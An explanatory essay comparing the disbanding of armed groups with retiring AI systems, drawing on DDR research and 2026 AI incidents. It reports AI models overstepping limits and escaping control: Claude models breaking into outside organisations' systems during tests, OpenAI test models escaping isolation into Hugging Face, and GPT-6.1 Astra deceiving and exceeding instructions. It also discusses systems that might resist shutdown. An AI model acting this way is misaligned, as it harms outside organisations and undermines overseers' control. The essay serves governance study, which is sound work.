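# Retiring or merging powerful AI systems: lessons from demobilizing armed groups

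## Armed groups, AI systems and why the two are compared

Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) is the usual sequence for disbanding an armed group. Its members hand in their weapons, leave their units and return to civilian life, normally after a civil war and often with United Nations support. *Disentangling the Determinants of Successful Demobilization and Reintegration* (Weinstein and Humphreys, 2005) dates the first formal programmes to a UN observer mission in Central America in 1989. Later UN operations ran them in countries including El Salvador, Cambodia, Mozambique, Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

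An organisation that wants to retire an AI system can face a similar problem. Many AI systems now work as agents, which take actions through software tools, often over many steps without a human approving each one. After a year or two in use, an agent may hold keys to databases and payment systems, keep notes on past work and pass tasks to other agents. Its users may no longer know how to do the work without it. Switching off the model deals with only some of this. People who run DDR programmes have decades of practice in dismantling armed groups, which also have power, internal organisation and dependants, and in keeping them from re-forming.

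### What DDR consists of

The UN's official definitions come from a note the Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in May 2005. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR's *Briefing Note for Senior Managers* (2019) reprints them.

Disarmament is "the collection, documentation, control and disposal" of weapons, from small arms and ammunition to explosives and heavy weapons. It covers combatants' weapons and often civilians' weapons, and includes setting up responsible management of any that remain.

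Demobilization is the "formal and controlled discharge of active combatants". Officials first process fighters, either individually in temporary centres or in large groups at camps (cantonment). Fighters then receive a support package of food, clothes, shelter, short-term training and tools. The UN calls this support reinsertion, and it lasts up to a year.

Reintegration is the slow part, in which former fighters acquire civilian status and find lasting work and income, mostly in local communities and with no fixed end date. In a further report in 2011, the Secretary-General added that jobs alone are rarely enough, and that counselling, reconciliation and a way into politics also matter.

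Some fighters go through military integration instead of becoming civilians, which means that members of a former rival force are taken into a single army. The UN allowed for this in a 2000 definition, quoted by Weinstein and Humphreys, under which demobilization "may be followed by recruitment into a new, unified military force".

The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR lists the preconditions for a full DDR programme as a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the peace process, willingness among the warring parties and a minimum guarantee of security. Where these are missing, practitioners use looser tools, such as local projects to reduce violence. DDR is supposed to be voluntary for both the group and each member, although the working group acknowledges that some participants enter after capture or under duress.

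### The commitment problem

The best-known explanation of why an armed group would refuse to disarm even on good terms comes from the political scientist Barbara Walter. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) sets out to explain why 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation between 1940 and 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Failure to find a compromise does not explain the difference, because the two sides held formal talks in 17 of the 41 civil wars in the data, and 94 percent of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

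Walter's explanation is based on what happens to the armies. Two states that make peace keep their own forces, so each can watch the other and fortify its border, and if one cheats, the other is roughly where it was before. But the parties to a civil war have to dissolve their forces into one state, so each side's promises cover a period in which nobody will be able to enforce them. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a party will not give up its power if nothing will hold the other side to its promises afterwards.

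Walter argues that disarming in small, matched steps does not solve this problem. However gradual the plan, each group eventually becomes too weak to defend itself, and its opponent need only wait until then to attack. Both sides can foresee this, so they stall or back out early. Making the plan very safe does not help much either, because even a 5 percent risk may be unacceptable if the risk is annihilation. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance at first, because they are untested and full of people from the two warring sides.

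On this account, a third-party guarantor can work. This is an outside power that protects each side while it disarms and punishes whoever breaks the terms. Walter sets three conditions for a credible guarantee. The guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish either side and the will to use it, and some costly way of showing resolve, such as troops on the ground. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the Patriotic Front, the main rebel alliance, signed the Lancaster House Agreement only after Britain had agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Many of the assembly points for its fighters were also near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the fighters could escape if attacked.

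The numbers fit the theory closely. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement. Of the 35 without one, 33 ended in outright victory for one side. In the two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband, so they never went through the dangerous period.

Six cases is a small number, and the correlation could arise because outside powers prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to hold. Walter also grants that no guarantee will end a war that the combatants want to continue. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* disputes the idea that a settlement needs forceful guarantees. One of Walter's own cases, the 1972 settlement in Sudan, is consistent with that doubt. Its outside guarantee was little more than a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor,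 but the settlement included detailed terms for regional self-government and a southern army command split equally between northerners and southerners. Walter's later book accordingly gives weight to power-sharing pacts as well as to outside guarantees.

### Spoilers

Fear explains only some of the resistance. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) objects that theories like Walter's explain every violation of a peace agreement as self-protection, when some leaders want more power than the agreement gives them. He uses the term "spoilers" for leaders and parties who believe that peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

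He sorts them mainly by what they want:

- A limited spoiler has bounded goals, such as a share of power, redress of a grievance or safety for its followers. It may hold to those goals at great cost, but a settlement that meets them can include it.
- A greedy spoiler has goals that grow when the costs and risks are low and shrink when they are high. A settlement can include it too, provided that someone prevents it from adding demands.
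- A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. Any agreement it signs is a tactic, and the only options are to defeat it or to push it so far to the margins that it can do little harm.

Misjudging a spoiler's type can be disastrous. When the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected an election result in Angola in 1992 and went back to war, about 300,000 people died. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections, but eventually accepted defeat at the polls and disarmed. Stedman finds that the outside bodies overseeing a peace process too often choose inducement, giving the spoiler what it asks for, without first working out which type they face. The type is hardest to identify when spoilers have signed the agreement, because they comply just enough to look sincere while keeping their military strength. Stedman calls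 these findings provisional, and they come from a handful of cases.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

The word "system" covers several things that an owner has to deal with separately.

An AI model consists of its **weights**, the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto computers and runs it. Each running copy is an instance.

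The software around a model is ordinary code that feeds it text, carries out the actions specified in its output, and sets its standing instructions. Many such programs, run by different organisations, can use the same model weights.

A **credential** is a key, token, certificate or account that lets a person or program into a system. Disabling one may not end access permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything that identity entitles it to. After revocation alone, an agent may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which someone could reactivate.

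Many AI agents keep records between tasks and create further material from them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, lists what a full rollback should cover: the original memory, summaries, search indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, files shared with others and outputs already sent elsewhere. An operator who deletes a note may leave behind a summary that an agent wrote from it. The survey presents this list as a requirement that earlier studies give reason for but do not prove.

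**Other agents.** An agent can delegate some of its authority to a second agent, which can pass it on again. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for managing such chains across organisations, works out who should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. Call the whole network of delegations G and the withdrawn link e. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that some chain of valid delegations connects to the original source of authority. The agents that should lose their authority are then

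reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}),

that is, those that a chain reached before the cut and no chain reaches after it. Suppose agent A delegates to B and to C, and both of them delegate to D. If A withdraws its delegation to B, then B loses its authority, but D keeps its own through C. A rule that cut off everything downstream of B would wrongly disable D. A rule that stopped at the boundary of one organisation would have the opposite fault, and miss agents that B had authorised elsewhere.

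**Users and operators.** People build their work around a system, and some of the effects outlast it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for what stays in an institution after a system is withdrawn: procedures designed around its outputs, old scores kept in the records as if they were facts, and staff who have lost the skill to do the job themselves. The evidence is uneven. One of Frimpong's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong accepts that any lasting influence there is inferred, since no public account describes how the company hired afterwards.

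An AI system has many parts, so it can be hard to say where one system ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability, points out that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like a single agent is often a group of instances running on several models. An owner has to decide what the system includes before retiring it, while an army commander with a list of names can mostly skip this step.

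### Retiring, replacing and merging

Retiring a model means ending users' access to it, whether or not the owner keeps the weights. A retired model may sit in storage for years, and the owner could run it again. Decommissioning is the broader process of taking the system out of use, which covers its access, data, copies and whatever depends on it.

In a replacement, a successor takes over the old system's work, so the owner has to transfer much of the old system's access and memory instead of shutting it all down. The danger also shifts, from leaving people without a service to passing on permissions that nobody has reviewed.

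An organisation can merge another's AI system into its own stack, meaning the models, software, data and permissions it runs together. This kind of merger most resembles military integration, because the incoming system keeps working under new control. Developers can also merge the models themselves. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, and in weight merging, they combine the weights of two or more models arithmetically. Both methods produce a model with traits of its sources, but the source models still exist as files that someone has to keep or delete.

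### What corresponds to what

| Armed group | AI system | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Credentials, permissions and tools | Good. Both give the power to act, and people hide or forget both. |
| Command structure | Delegation links between agents | Good. Cutting one link may leave another path open. |
| Register of fighters | Inventory of instances, copies and stored memory | Partial. A fighter is one person; a model may have any number of identical copies. |
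| Former fighters' communities | Users and operators | Partial. A community takes fighters in; users lose something they rely on. |
| Unified national army | Successor, or another organisation's stack | Partial. Soldiers keep their loyalties; a system brings its permissions, data and habits. |
| Third-party guarantor | Court, regulator or auditor that holds the owner to its promises | Weak, unless the system has some power to refuse. |
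| Spoiler | People who want the system kept running, and possibly the system itself | Uncertain. It depends on whether the system pursues goals of its own. |
| Remobilization (a disbanded group's return to organised violence) | A restart from stored weights, or use of a surviving credential | Partial. One forgotten copy is enough, and nobody has to recruit anyone. |

The comparison is closest for the mechanical parts of DDR, which are finding out what exists, removing the means to act and breaking up chains of authority. It is weaker for the parts that involve persuading people and giving them a livelihood.

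### Where the comparison breaks

When UN staff destroy a rifle, that rifle is gone. But anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly, and the copy works as well as the original, so deleting a file shows only that this one file no longer exists. Unlike deaths in a conflict, a model's retirement can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake, as long as the owner keeps the weights under guard.

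The owner can also normally cut off access without negotiating with anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contract framework in which revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of the agents below it, without needing the agent's cooperation. In Walter's terms, only one side disarms, and that side usually has no army. The four preconditions for DDR and the rule that it be voluntary have no obvious equivalent for AI systems.

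The same proposal identifies several limits to this advantage. Stopping one agent may mean intervening with every other agent it has set to work. Shutdown may be too expensive where people depend on the service, in which case the proposal would have the owner narrow the agent's scope and follow notice periods that the parties agreed in advance. An agent may also be able to resist. Revocation determines whether an agent's later acts have legal authority, but stopping those acts still requires a technical control that works. The less an owner can rely on such controls, the closer the situation comes to the one Walter describes. A milder commitment problem can also arise between people, for instance when two companies combine their systems and each hesitates to hand over data or control first. Unlike the parties to a civil war, however, companies can go to court.

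Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model has interests at all. If it has none, the food, training and amnesties of a DDR programme have no counterpart, because there is nobody to receive them. The question of spoilers is partly separate, because a system that acts to avoid shutdown causes its owner much the same trouble whether or not it has interests. An owner may therefore have reason to think about the system's behaviour without first settling its moral status.

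Finally, fighters are separate people with families, home villages and sometimes a trade, and reintegration consists largely of helping them return to these. A model has no earlier civilian life to return to. Its copies also differ less from one another than a militia's members do. Stedman puts much weight on whether resistance comes from the leader or the followers, since a new leader can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. But copies of one set of weights running under the same instructions are likely to behave alike, so replacing one with another would probably change little.

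### Two separate literatures

No established body of research applies disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) to AI systems. The comparison combines political science on how civil wars end with technical and legal work on how to revoke, remove and retire AI systems, two literatures that developed separately. Each has evidence for its own claims, but nobody has tested whether lessons from one apply to the other, so each parallel needs its own justification.

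Some work comes close to this comparison. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He argues that commitment problems would be especially likely in such a conflict, partly because sudden jumps in AI capability would shift the balance of power and undo earlier bargains. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. These proposals are meant to avoid a war, and they leave open how to stand down a system already in use. In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu borrow from arms control and propose that regulators track model weights and their training history, much as treaties have tracked physical hardware.

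The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has made the most direct attempt to study the end of an AI system's life in a security setting. Its *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) announced a two-year project in March 2026 under Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University. Its three questions are what counts as the end of life of software, what forms decommissioning can take, and whether repurposing a system can be a way of decommissioning it. The first is hard to answer because software changes over time rather than wearing out, so someone has to decide when it is no longer fit for its purpose. UNIDIR also notes that civil and military users increasingly share data and infrastructure, which complicates deciding when and how to take a military system out of service.

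UNIDIR does not appear to have published any findings from the project by early December 2026. In June, Assaad co-wrote a blog post, *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, with the lawyer Jessica Dorsey and two other scholars. The post names decommissioning as the last phase of the engineering lifecycle but concentrates on the earlier phases, especially planning. It does recommend keeping records from the planning phase onward of what the system is for, who is accountable for it and how it has performed. Such records would help anyone retiring a system.

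## How well demobilization programmes have worked

DDR can offer lessons for AI only if it works on armed groups, and the evidence that it does is limited. Programmes have disarmed tens of thousands of fighters at a time, sometimes in countries that then stayed at peace. It is much less clear that the programmes caused the peace, or that fighters who go through one do better than those who go home without one.

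### Participants and non-participants in Sierra Leone

Observers generally count Sierra Leone's programme as a success, and Liberia and Burundi copied parts of it. The programme took three attempts. Fewer than 5,000 fighters registered in 1998, and just over 20,000 in 1999 and 2000, before the war resumed. Close to 50,000 disarmed in 2001 and 2002, after British troops intervened and the UN reinforced its peacekeepers. In all, the programme demobilized more than 70,000 people, or 89 percent of all fighters.

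Weinstein and Humphreys studied whether this success also showed up in individual fighters' lives. Between June and August 2003, a little over a year after the war ended, their team surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all five factions. Interviewers went to randomly chosen areas, listed ex-combatants with the help of chiefs, youth coordinators and training centres, and in most places picked people at random from those lists. The sample included both fighters who had gone through DDR and fighters who had gone home on their own.

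The main measure was acceptance, scored from 0 to 1 based on whether respondents had problems with their families and neighbours. More than 90 percent had no problems, but at least 6 percent did, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, which would mean nearly 5,000 people nationally. The paper's introduction describes these problems as severe and extending to work and politics, but in its detailed results the 6 percent includes people who had only minor trouble gaining acceptance. The true figure may be higher, because the survey missed fighters who had left to fight in Liberia or Côte d'Ivoire.

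Fighters who had gone through DDR gained acceptance no more easily than those who had not. Public works projects and UN troops made no clear difference either, and members of the main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front, had more trouble where more UN troops were stationed. Acceptance seems to have improved with time. In *What the Fighters Say* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2004), an interim report on the same survey, 13 percent of fighters recalled trouble with neighbours at the end of the war, and only 5 percent still had it when interviewed. An evaluator who followed only participants could easily have credited the programme with that improvement.

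The best predictor of rejection was how abusive a fighter's unit had been. The researchers could not observe abuse directly, so they built an index from the answers of people who had fought for the same faction in the same area and period. The index covers whether a fighter would have been punished for stealing, amputating or raping without orders, how the unit obtained food, and what it did for civilians. With other factors held constant, acceptance was about 0.13 lower at the most abusive end of the index than at the least abusive end, a difference more than twice the size of any other coefficient in the model. Women and younger fighters did not find it significantly harder than others to gain acceptance.

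This finding is less secure than it looks. Each fighter's own answers counted towards his unit's score, so a person inclined to report problems might report both an abusive unit and hostile neighbours. When Weinstein and Humphreys recalculated the score from comrades' answers alone, the link held in a simple comparison but disappeared once they controlled for faction and other factors.

### Selection effects and other explanations

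Weinstein and Humphreys consider three explanations for the lack of difference between participants and non-participants.

The simplest explanation is that DDR had no effect on whether individual fighters were accepted back home. The war had ended decisively, and going home may have been fairly easy whether or not a fighter had enrolled.

Alternatively, differences between the people who enrolled and those who did not (a selection effect) may have hidden a real benefit. If DDR took on the hardest cases, it might have helped them a great deal and still only brought them level with everyone else. The data offer little support for this. Members of the Revolutionary United Front and its allies might have expected the worst reception, but their enrolment rate was only slightly higher, at 88 percent against 85 percent for the other factions. The researchers also matched participants with non-participants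 who had the same estimated chance of enrolling, given their age, sex, wealth, education, faction and location. Both groups had an average acceptance score of 0.96, and the difference was zero before and after matching.

Finally, acceptance was not significantly higher in places where a larger share of fighters had demobilized. This gives little support to the idea that the programme, which enrolled almost nine in ten fighters, also helped the rest by making their communities calmer.

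The researchers therefore favour the first explanation, but advise caution. Their tests of the other two are not very strong. The characteristics they used for matching explain only 7 percent of the variation in who enrolled, so most of the reasons for enrolling were not measured. Comparing areas cannot detect a benefit that reached the whole country, such as the break-up of the factions' armies. And because nearly everyone reported full acceptance, the programme could hardly have raised it.

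It is also hard to say which way selection would bias the result. To register, a fighter had to hand in a weapon or be claimed by a commander. Humphreys and Weinstein point out that this may have shut out people who had no gun or whose commander ignored them, especially women and children. *When Peace Excludes*, a summary from Georgetown University's institute GIWPS, adds that many women avoid such programmes because of stigma and so lose access to training and health care. The non-participants probably included both people who did not need help and people who needed it but could not get it.

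### A comparison group by accident in Burundi

An administrative failure in Burundi gave researchers a better comparison. In *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life*, Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii (2013) studied the programme that followed the country's civil war of 1993 to 2004. Almost every demobilized fighter received a cash allowance and had access to counselling. The main benefit was a separate package, worth up to 600,000 Burundian francs (about $1,200 at local purchasing power), for schooling, vocational training or goods to start a business. Of the roughly 13,000 people who were due for it by 2007, 96 percent chose the business goods, such as stock for a small shop, a motorbike to use as a taxi, or a cow.

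In 2006 the programme divided the work by region among three charities. Two of them began delivering packages late that year. The third, Africare, had barely set up in the central provinces when it fell into a contract dispute with the national DDR commission, and fighters there had to wait until August 2007. The researchers surveyed fighters in June and July, while those packages were still on hold. The delay had nothing to do with fighters' own needs or wishes, so self-selection could not explain a difference between the regions. To account for other differences, the researchers matched fighters in the two areas on personal and community characteristics.

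An earlier round of the programme had already reached some fighters in the Africare region, and the dispute affected only 53 percent of those entitled to a package there. A simple comparison between regions would therefore understate the effect. A longer draft of the study, also called *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life*, corrects for this by dividing the difference between regions by 0.53. A gap of 10 percentage points would imply an effect of about 19 points on the people who went without a package. The draft treats the uncorrected figure as a lower bound and the corrected one as an upper bound.

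The package cut the share of former fighters in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points. It improved their livelihoods moderately, although most still worked in agriculture.

The reintegration package had little or no effect on fighters' politics. Among fighters with access to it, 81 percent said civilian life was better than life as a combatant, compared with 71 percent of those without, but this gap could be due to chance. In both groups, 68 percent were very satisfied with the peace accords. Of those with access, 82 percent were willing to give the government more time to solve the country's problems, compared with 90 percent of those without, and this difference could also be due to chance. Reintegration programmes are often based on the idea that people who are better off will become more attached to the peace, but the study found no convincing evidence of that.

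Gilligan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found programmes ineffective because they looked only at people who had chosen to take part. When a programme is open to everyone, the people who stay out tend to have the least to gain, and comparing them with participants makes the programme look ineffective. This is a plausible criticism of the Sierra Leone result, though the registration rule there complicates it.

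The Burundi study has its own weaknesses. It surveyed the fighters at most nine months after they had received their packages, and the sample contained fewer than 400 former rebels, none of them from the capital. The researchers asked about attitudes because they could not find detailed enough data on crime or violence. They also had to assume that no other difference between the regions affected the results, and they could not test this assumption.

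### Why one measure of success is not enough

Besides acceptance, the Sierra Leone survey measured whether a fighter had work, whether he had stopped turning to faction leaders for help, and whether he believed that elections could bring change. These outcomes were almost unrelated, even though a man with a job and friendly neighbours would seem to have less need of his old commander. In the table, 1 would mean that two outcomes always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated.

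| | Acceptance | Work | Left the faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 0.01 | | |
| **Left the faction** | −0.05 | −0.05 | |
| **Trust in elections** | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The figures for acceptance may be low partly because so few people reported any problem. But the other outcomes were unrelated too, even though they varied more. About 12 percent had no work, 21 percent still turned to faction leaders, and nearly 30 percent did not trust elections.

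The same background could help with one outcome and hurt with another. Fighters who had joined for political reasons had more trouble gaining acceptance, but they were more likely to have left their faction and to trust elections. Members of abusive units were less accepted but no less likely to have work, and they were, if anything, more likely to have broken with their faction. Weinstein and Humphreys suggest that some of these people were isolated because they had rejected their old comrades and nobody else had accepted them. An official who checked only whether they had left their faction would have counted them as successes.

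Other programmes have improved one outcome while worsening another. *Reintegrating Former Members of Nonstate Armed Groups* (Morel and Lulseged, 2025) describes a randomized trial by Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi of village forums in Sierra Leone, where victims spoke about wartime atrocities and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The forums increased forgiveness and strengthened social networks, but they also worsened depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In Aceh, Indonesia, grants to areas affected by conflict were meant to help victims and build trust, but Barron and colleagues found that villages in the scheme became less accepting of former fighters. This may be because former fighters took money intended for civilians, or because the scheme gave villagers the confidence to refuse fighters' demands. The second explanation would make the lower acceptance less worrying.

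### Who returns to crime

None of these outcomes directly measures whether a former fighter goes back to violence. Kaplan and Nussio (2018), in *Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia*, came closer by combining a representative survey of former members of several armed groups with police records showing which respondents had returned to crime or to an armed group. The factors most strongly associated with going back were antisocial personality traits, weak family ties, little education and the presence of criminal groups.

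According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the study also found that people who had joined an armed group for personal motives were more likely to commit crimes after leaving it, while people with children were less likely to. Worsening economic prospects and threats to their safety had little effect. Colombia Reports' *Education key to keep Colombia's ex-combatants on the straight and narrow* (2016) concludes that education matters and employment does not. It also gives the reintegration agency's own recidivism rate, 20 percent of about 60,000 registered ex-combatants.

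These correlations don't establish that more schooling would keep anyone out of crime, because people with steadier lives may be both more likely to finish school and less likely to offend. Police records also miss offenders who were never caught.

The link with nearby criminal groups suggests that outside temptation matters as well as a person's character. *Recidivism Risks in the "Differential Assistance" Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups* (Downing, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people in a different Colombian programme, for those leaving criminal groups. Half said someone had invited them to join or rejoin an armed group since they enrolled, often with an offer of money.

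### Why few programmes have been randomized

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. If 200 people are eligible for 100 places, the organisers fill the places by lottery and then follow all 200 people. Because chance alone decided who took part, any systematic difference between the groups must come from the programme.

In 2005 Weinstein and Humphreys knew of no DDR programme evaluated in this way. UN staff had discussed the idea but were wary of changing politically sensitive programmes for research. Their caution is understandable, since a lottery would deny help to some people who had just given up their weapons, perhaps because they were promised it. The draft of the Burundi study says there is "no realistic hope" of fully randomizing an emergency programme in a fragile country. It recommends randomizing single features instead, such as whether aid goes to individuals or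 to communities, and looking for other administrative failures that created comparison groups.

Some smaller projects have worked, including a trial of farm training for former fighters in Liberia. But Morel and Lulseged reviewed the experimental and quasi-experimental studies for the British government and concluded that the evidence is still too limited to support strong policy recommendations. Most of it comes from poor countries and from conflicts without deep ideological or religious divisions. They call for larger trials that could separate the effects of cash, training and therapy, and for studies that follow people over several years.

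Two recent studies begin to fill some of the gaps. *From Workfare to Economic and Sociopolitical Stability* (Brandily, Mvukiyehe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a work programme in eastern Congo. The results suggest that a savings incentive and skills training can achieve more together than separately, mainly for women. The trial concerned economic support in a conflict zone, so its findings may not apply to former fighters. *Why do Armed Groups Return to War after Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration* (2026) introduces a dataset on whole armed groups from 1980 to 2020. Group-level data matter because surveys of individuals cannot settle whether DDR stops a group from going back to war.

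### Inferences for AI systems

None of these studies concerns AI, so the points below are inferences from them and not findings about AI.

In a survey in Sierra Leone, a unit's conduct was a better predictor of whether neighbours accepted its fighters than participation in DDR was. An owner deciding how far to trust an AI system, for instance before merging it with others, should likewise look closely at its record of conduct. Logs of how the system has used its permissions could provide that record. Judging an individual by its group's record may be fairer for AI than for fighters, since copies of a model differ less from one another. However, a fighter whom neighbours rejected was not necessarily dangerous, so a bad record might be a better guide to whether people will accept a system than to whether it will cause harm again.

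Completing a procedure is weak evidence that it worked. Most of Sierra Leone's fighters went through every stage of DDR, but researchers could not find evidence that it benefited them individually. Similarly, staff may complete every step of a decommissioning checklist while the system still has access somewhere or its users still cannot manage without it. One advantage for an AI owner is that engineers can test whether an old credential still works.

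Each outcome also needs its own measure. An owner could separately track what access the old system still has, how many copies of it remain, whether users can do their work and how well the successor performs. A single combined score would hide differences like the one in Burundi, where incomes rose but political attitudes hardly changed. For example, users could be happy with the successor while the old system's accounts are still active.

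Many AI owners could also run randomized trials, which DDR programmes have found very difficult. A company retiring a system across fifty offices could choose by lottery which offices switch first and compare them with the offices still waiting, as long as the system is safe enough to leave running in the meantime. This would show whether training or a longer handover helps users.

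## Planning the exit, its pace and the inventory

Before retiring an AI system, its owner has to decide what will happen to the system, how quickly to act and what exactly there is to deal with. Planners of disarmament programmes face similar decisions and have sometimes made them badly. In Iraq in 2003, American officials dissolved an army they had planned to keep. In Liberia later that year, the UN began disarming fighters with a poor estimate of their number.

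### Six ways to retire a system

| Option | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights and all copies | Nobody can steal or restart the model. | Nobody can undo it, and one surviving copy defeats the purpose. |
| Store the weights offline | The owner can reverse a mistake or study the model later. | Someone has to guard the files for as long as they exist. |
| Keep the model for internal use | Staff keep a useful tool, and customers cannot misuse it. | The model can still do harm, perhaps close to the owner's most sensitive systems. |
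| Restrict who can use it, or for what | The most valuable uses continue. | The owner has to keep checking who has access and what they do with it. |
| Replace it with a successor | Users keep a service. | Old permissions may pass to the successor without review. |
| Merge it into another system | The owner keeps what the system has accumulated. | Faults come along too, and separating the two later is hard. |

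An owner can combine these options because they apply to different parts of a system. For example, the owner might store the weights offline, delete the agent's memory, cancel its credentials and move its users to a successor.

Stored weights let the owner reverse a mistake, and they are also useful in investigations. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. For its September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic re-ran models from chosen points in the records, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. It also questioned the models and examined their internal activity. Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had deleted the weights after the tests.

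Restriction suits a system with one dangerous ability and many harmless ones. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model with the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities limited to a handful of partners, according to Fortune (2026).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI chose not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. It was mainly meant to be better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

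On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had found high levels of deception, and the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behaviour. This suggests that the danger was closely related to the model's main selling point, its persistence, so it would be difficult to remove one and keep the other.

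Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or postponed it. Ray reports that the company would not release it, while Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay. The difference matters for an exit plan because engineers have to keep working on a postponed model, whereas a cancelled one can be stored or deleted. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

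The decision was easier in one way because no customer relied on GPT-6.1 Astra yet. By contrast, many users protested when OpenAI suddenly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025.

### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate at both companies about whether to reserve their most capable future models for internal use. Some people see this as a solution and would give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Others think the companies should stop training new models altogether. The account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees hold each view.

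The case for using a model only internally is that outsiders can't reach it to misuse it, and the developer controls the computers it runs on. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and its research jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output in these jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

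Anthropic disagrees that this is enough. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Events in 2026 support this view. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, one of them by a research model it had never released.

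In those tests, Claude ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of those products would have blocked all three break-ins. A model that only staff can use may therefore be less closely guarded than one the public can use. Being able to stop a model in seconds also does little good if nobody notices a problem, and the earliest break-in happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

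Restricting a model to internal use protects against misuse by customers, but much less against the model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI appears to accept this. Jain said development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring. An owner that keeps a retired model for its staff therefore still needs a list of everything the model can access and a way to stop the model.

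### The dissolution of the Iraqi army

The dissolution of the Iraqi army is the best-known case of an exit carried out too fast. In March 2003, President George W. Bush and his advisers agreed that American forces would use the army to help keep order after the invasion. On 23 May, Paul Bremer, who had arrived in Baghdad eleven days earlier to run the occupation, issued an order dissolving it.

*US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2010) puts Iraq's armed forces at 385,000. Some American officers had already begun to bring soldiers back, and 137,000 had registered to return by mid-May 2003. Intelligence estimates suggested that most of the army could be back at work within two weeks. Before the war, American aircraft had dropped leaflets promising soldiers who refused to fight a place in the postwar army. Iraqi officers therefore saw the order to disband the army as a broken promise.

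The order included a one-month payment for the soldiers and did not stop them from applying to join the new army, as *Security Sector Reform*, part of the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, points out. But the Americans meant to build that army from scratch, and they had no plan for how several hundred thousand men would live in the meantime. Former soldiers rioted, and on 18 June American troops shot two of them dead at a protest in Baghdad, according to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf. After the riots, Bremer agreed to pay nearly 250,000 former soldiers $50 to $150 a month indefinitely.

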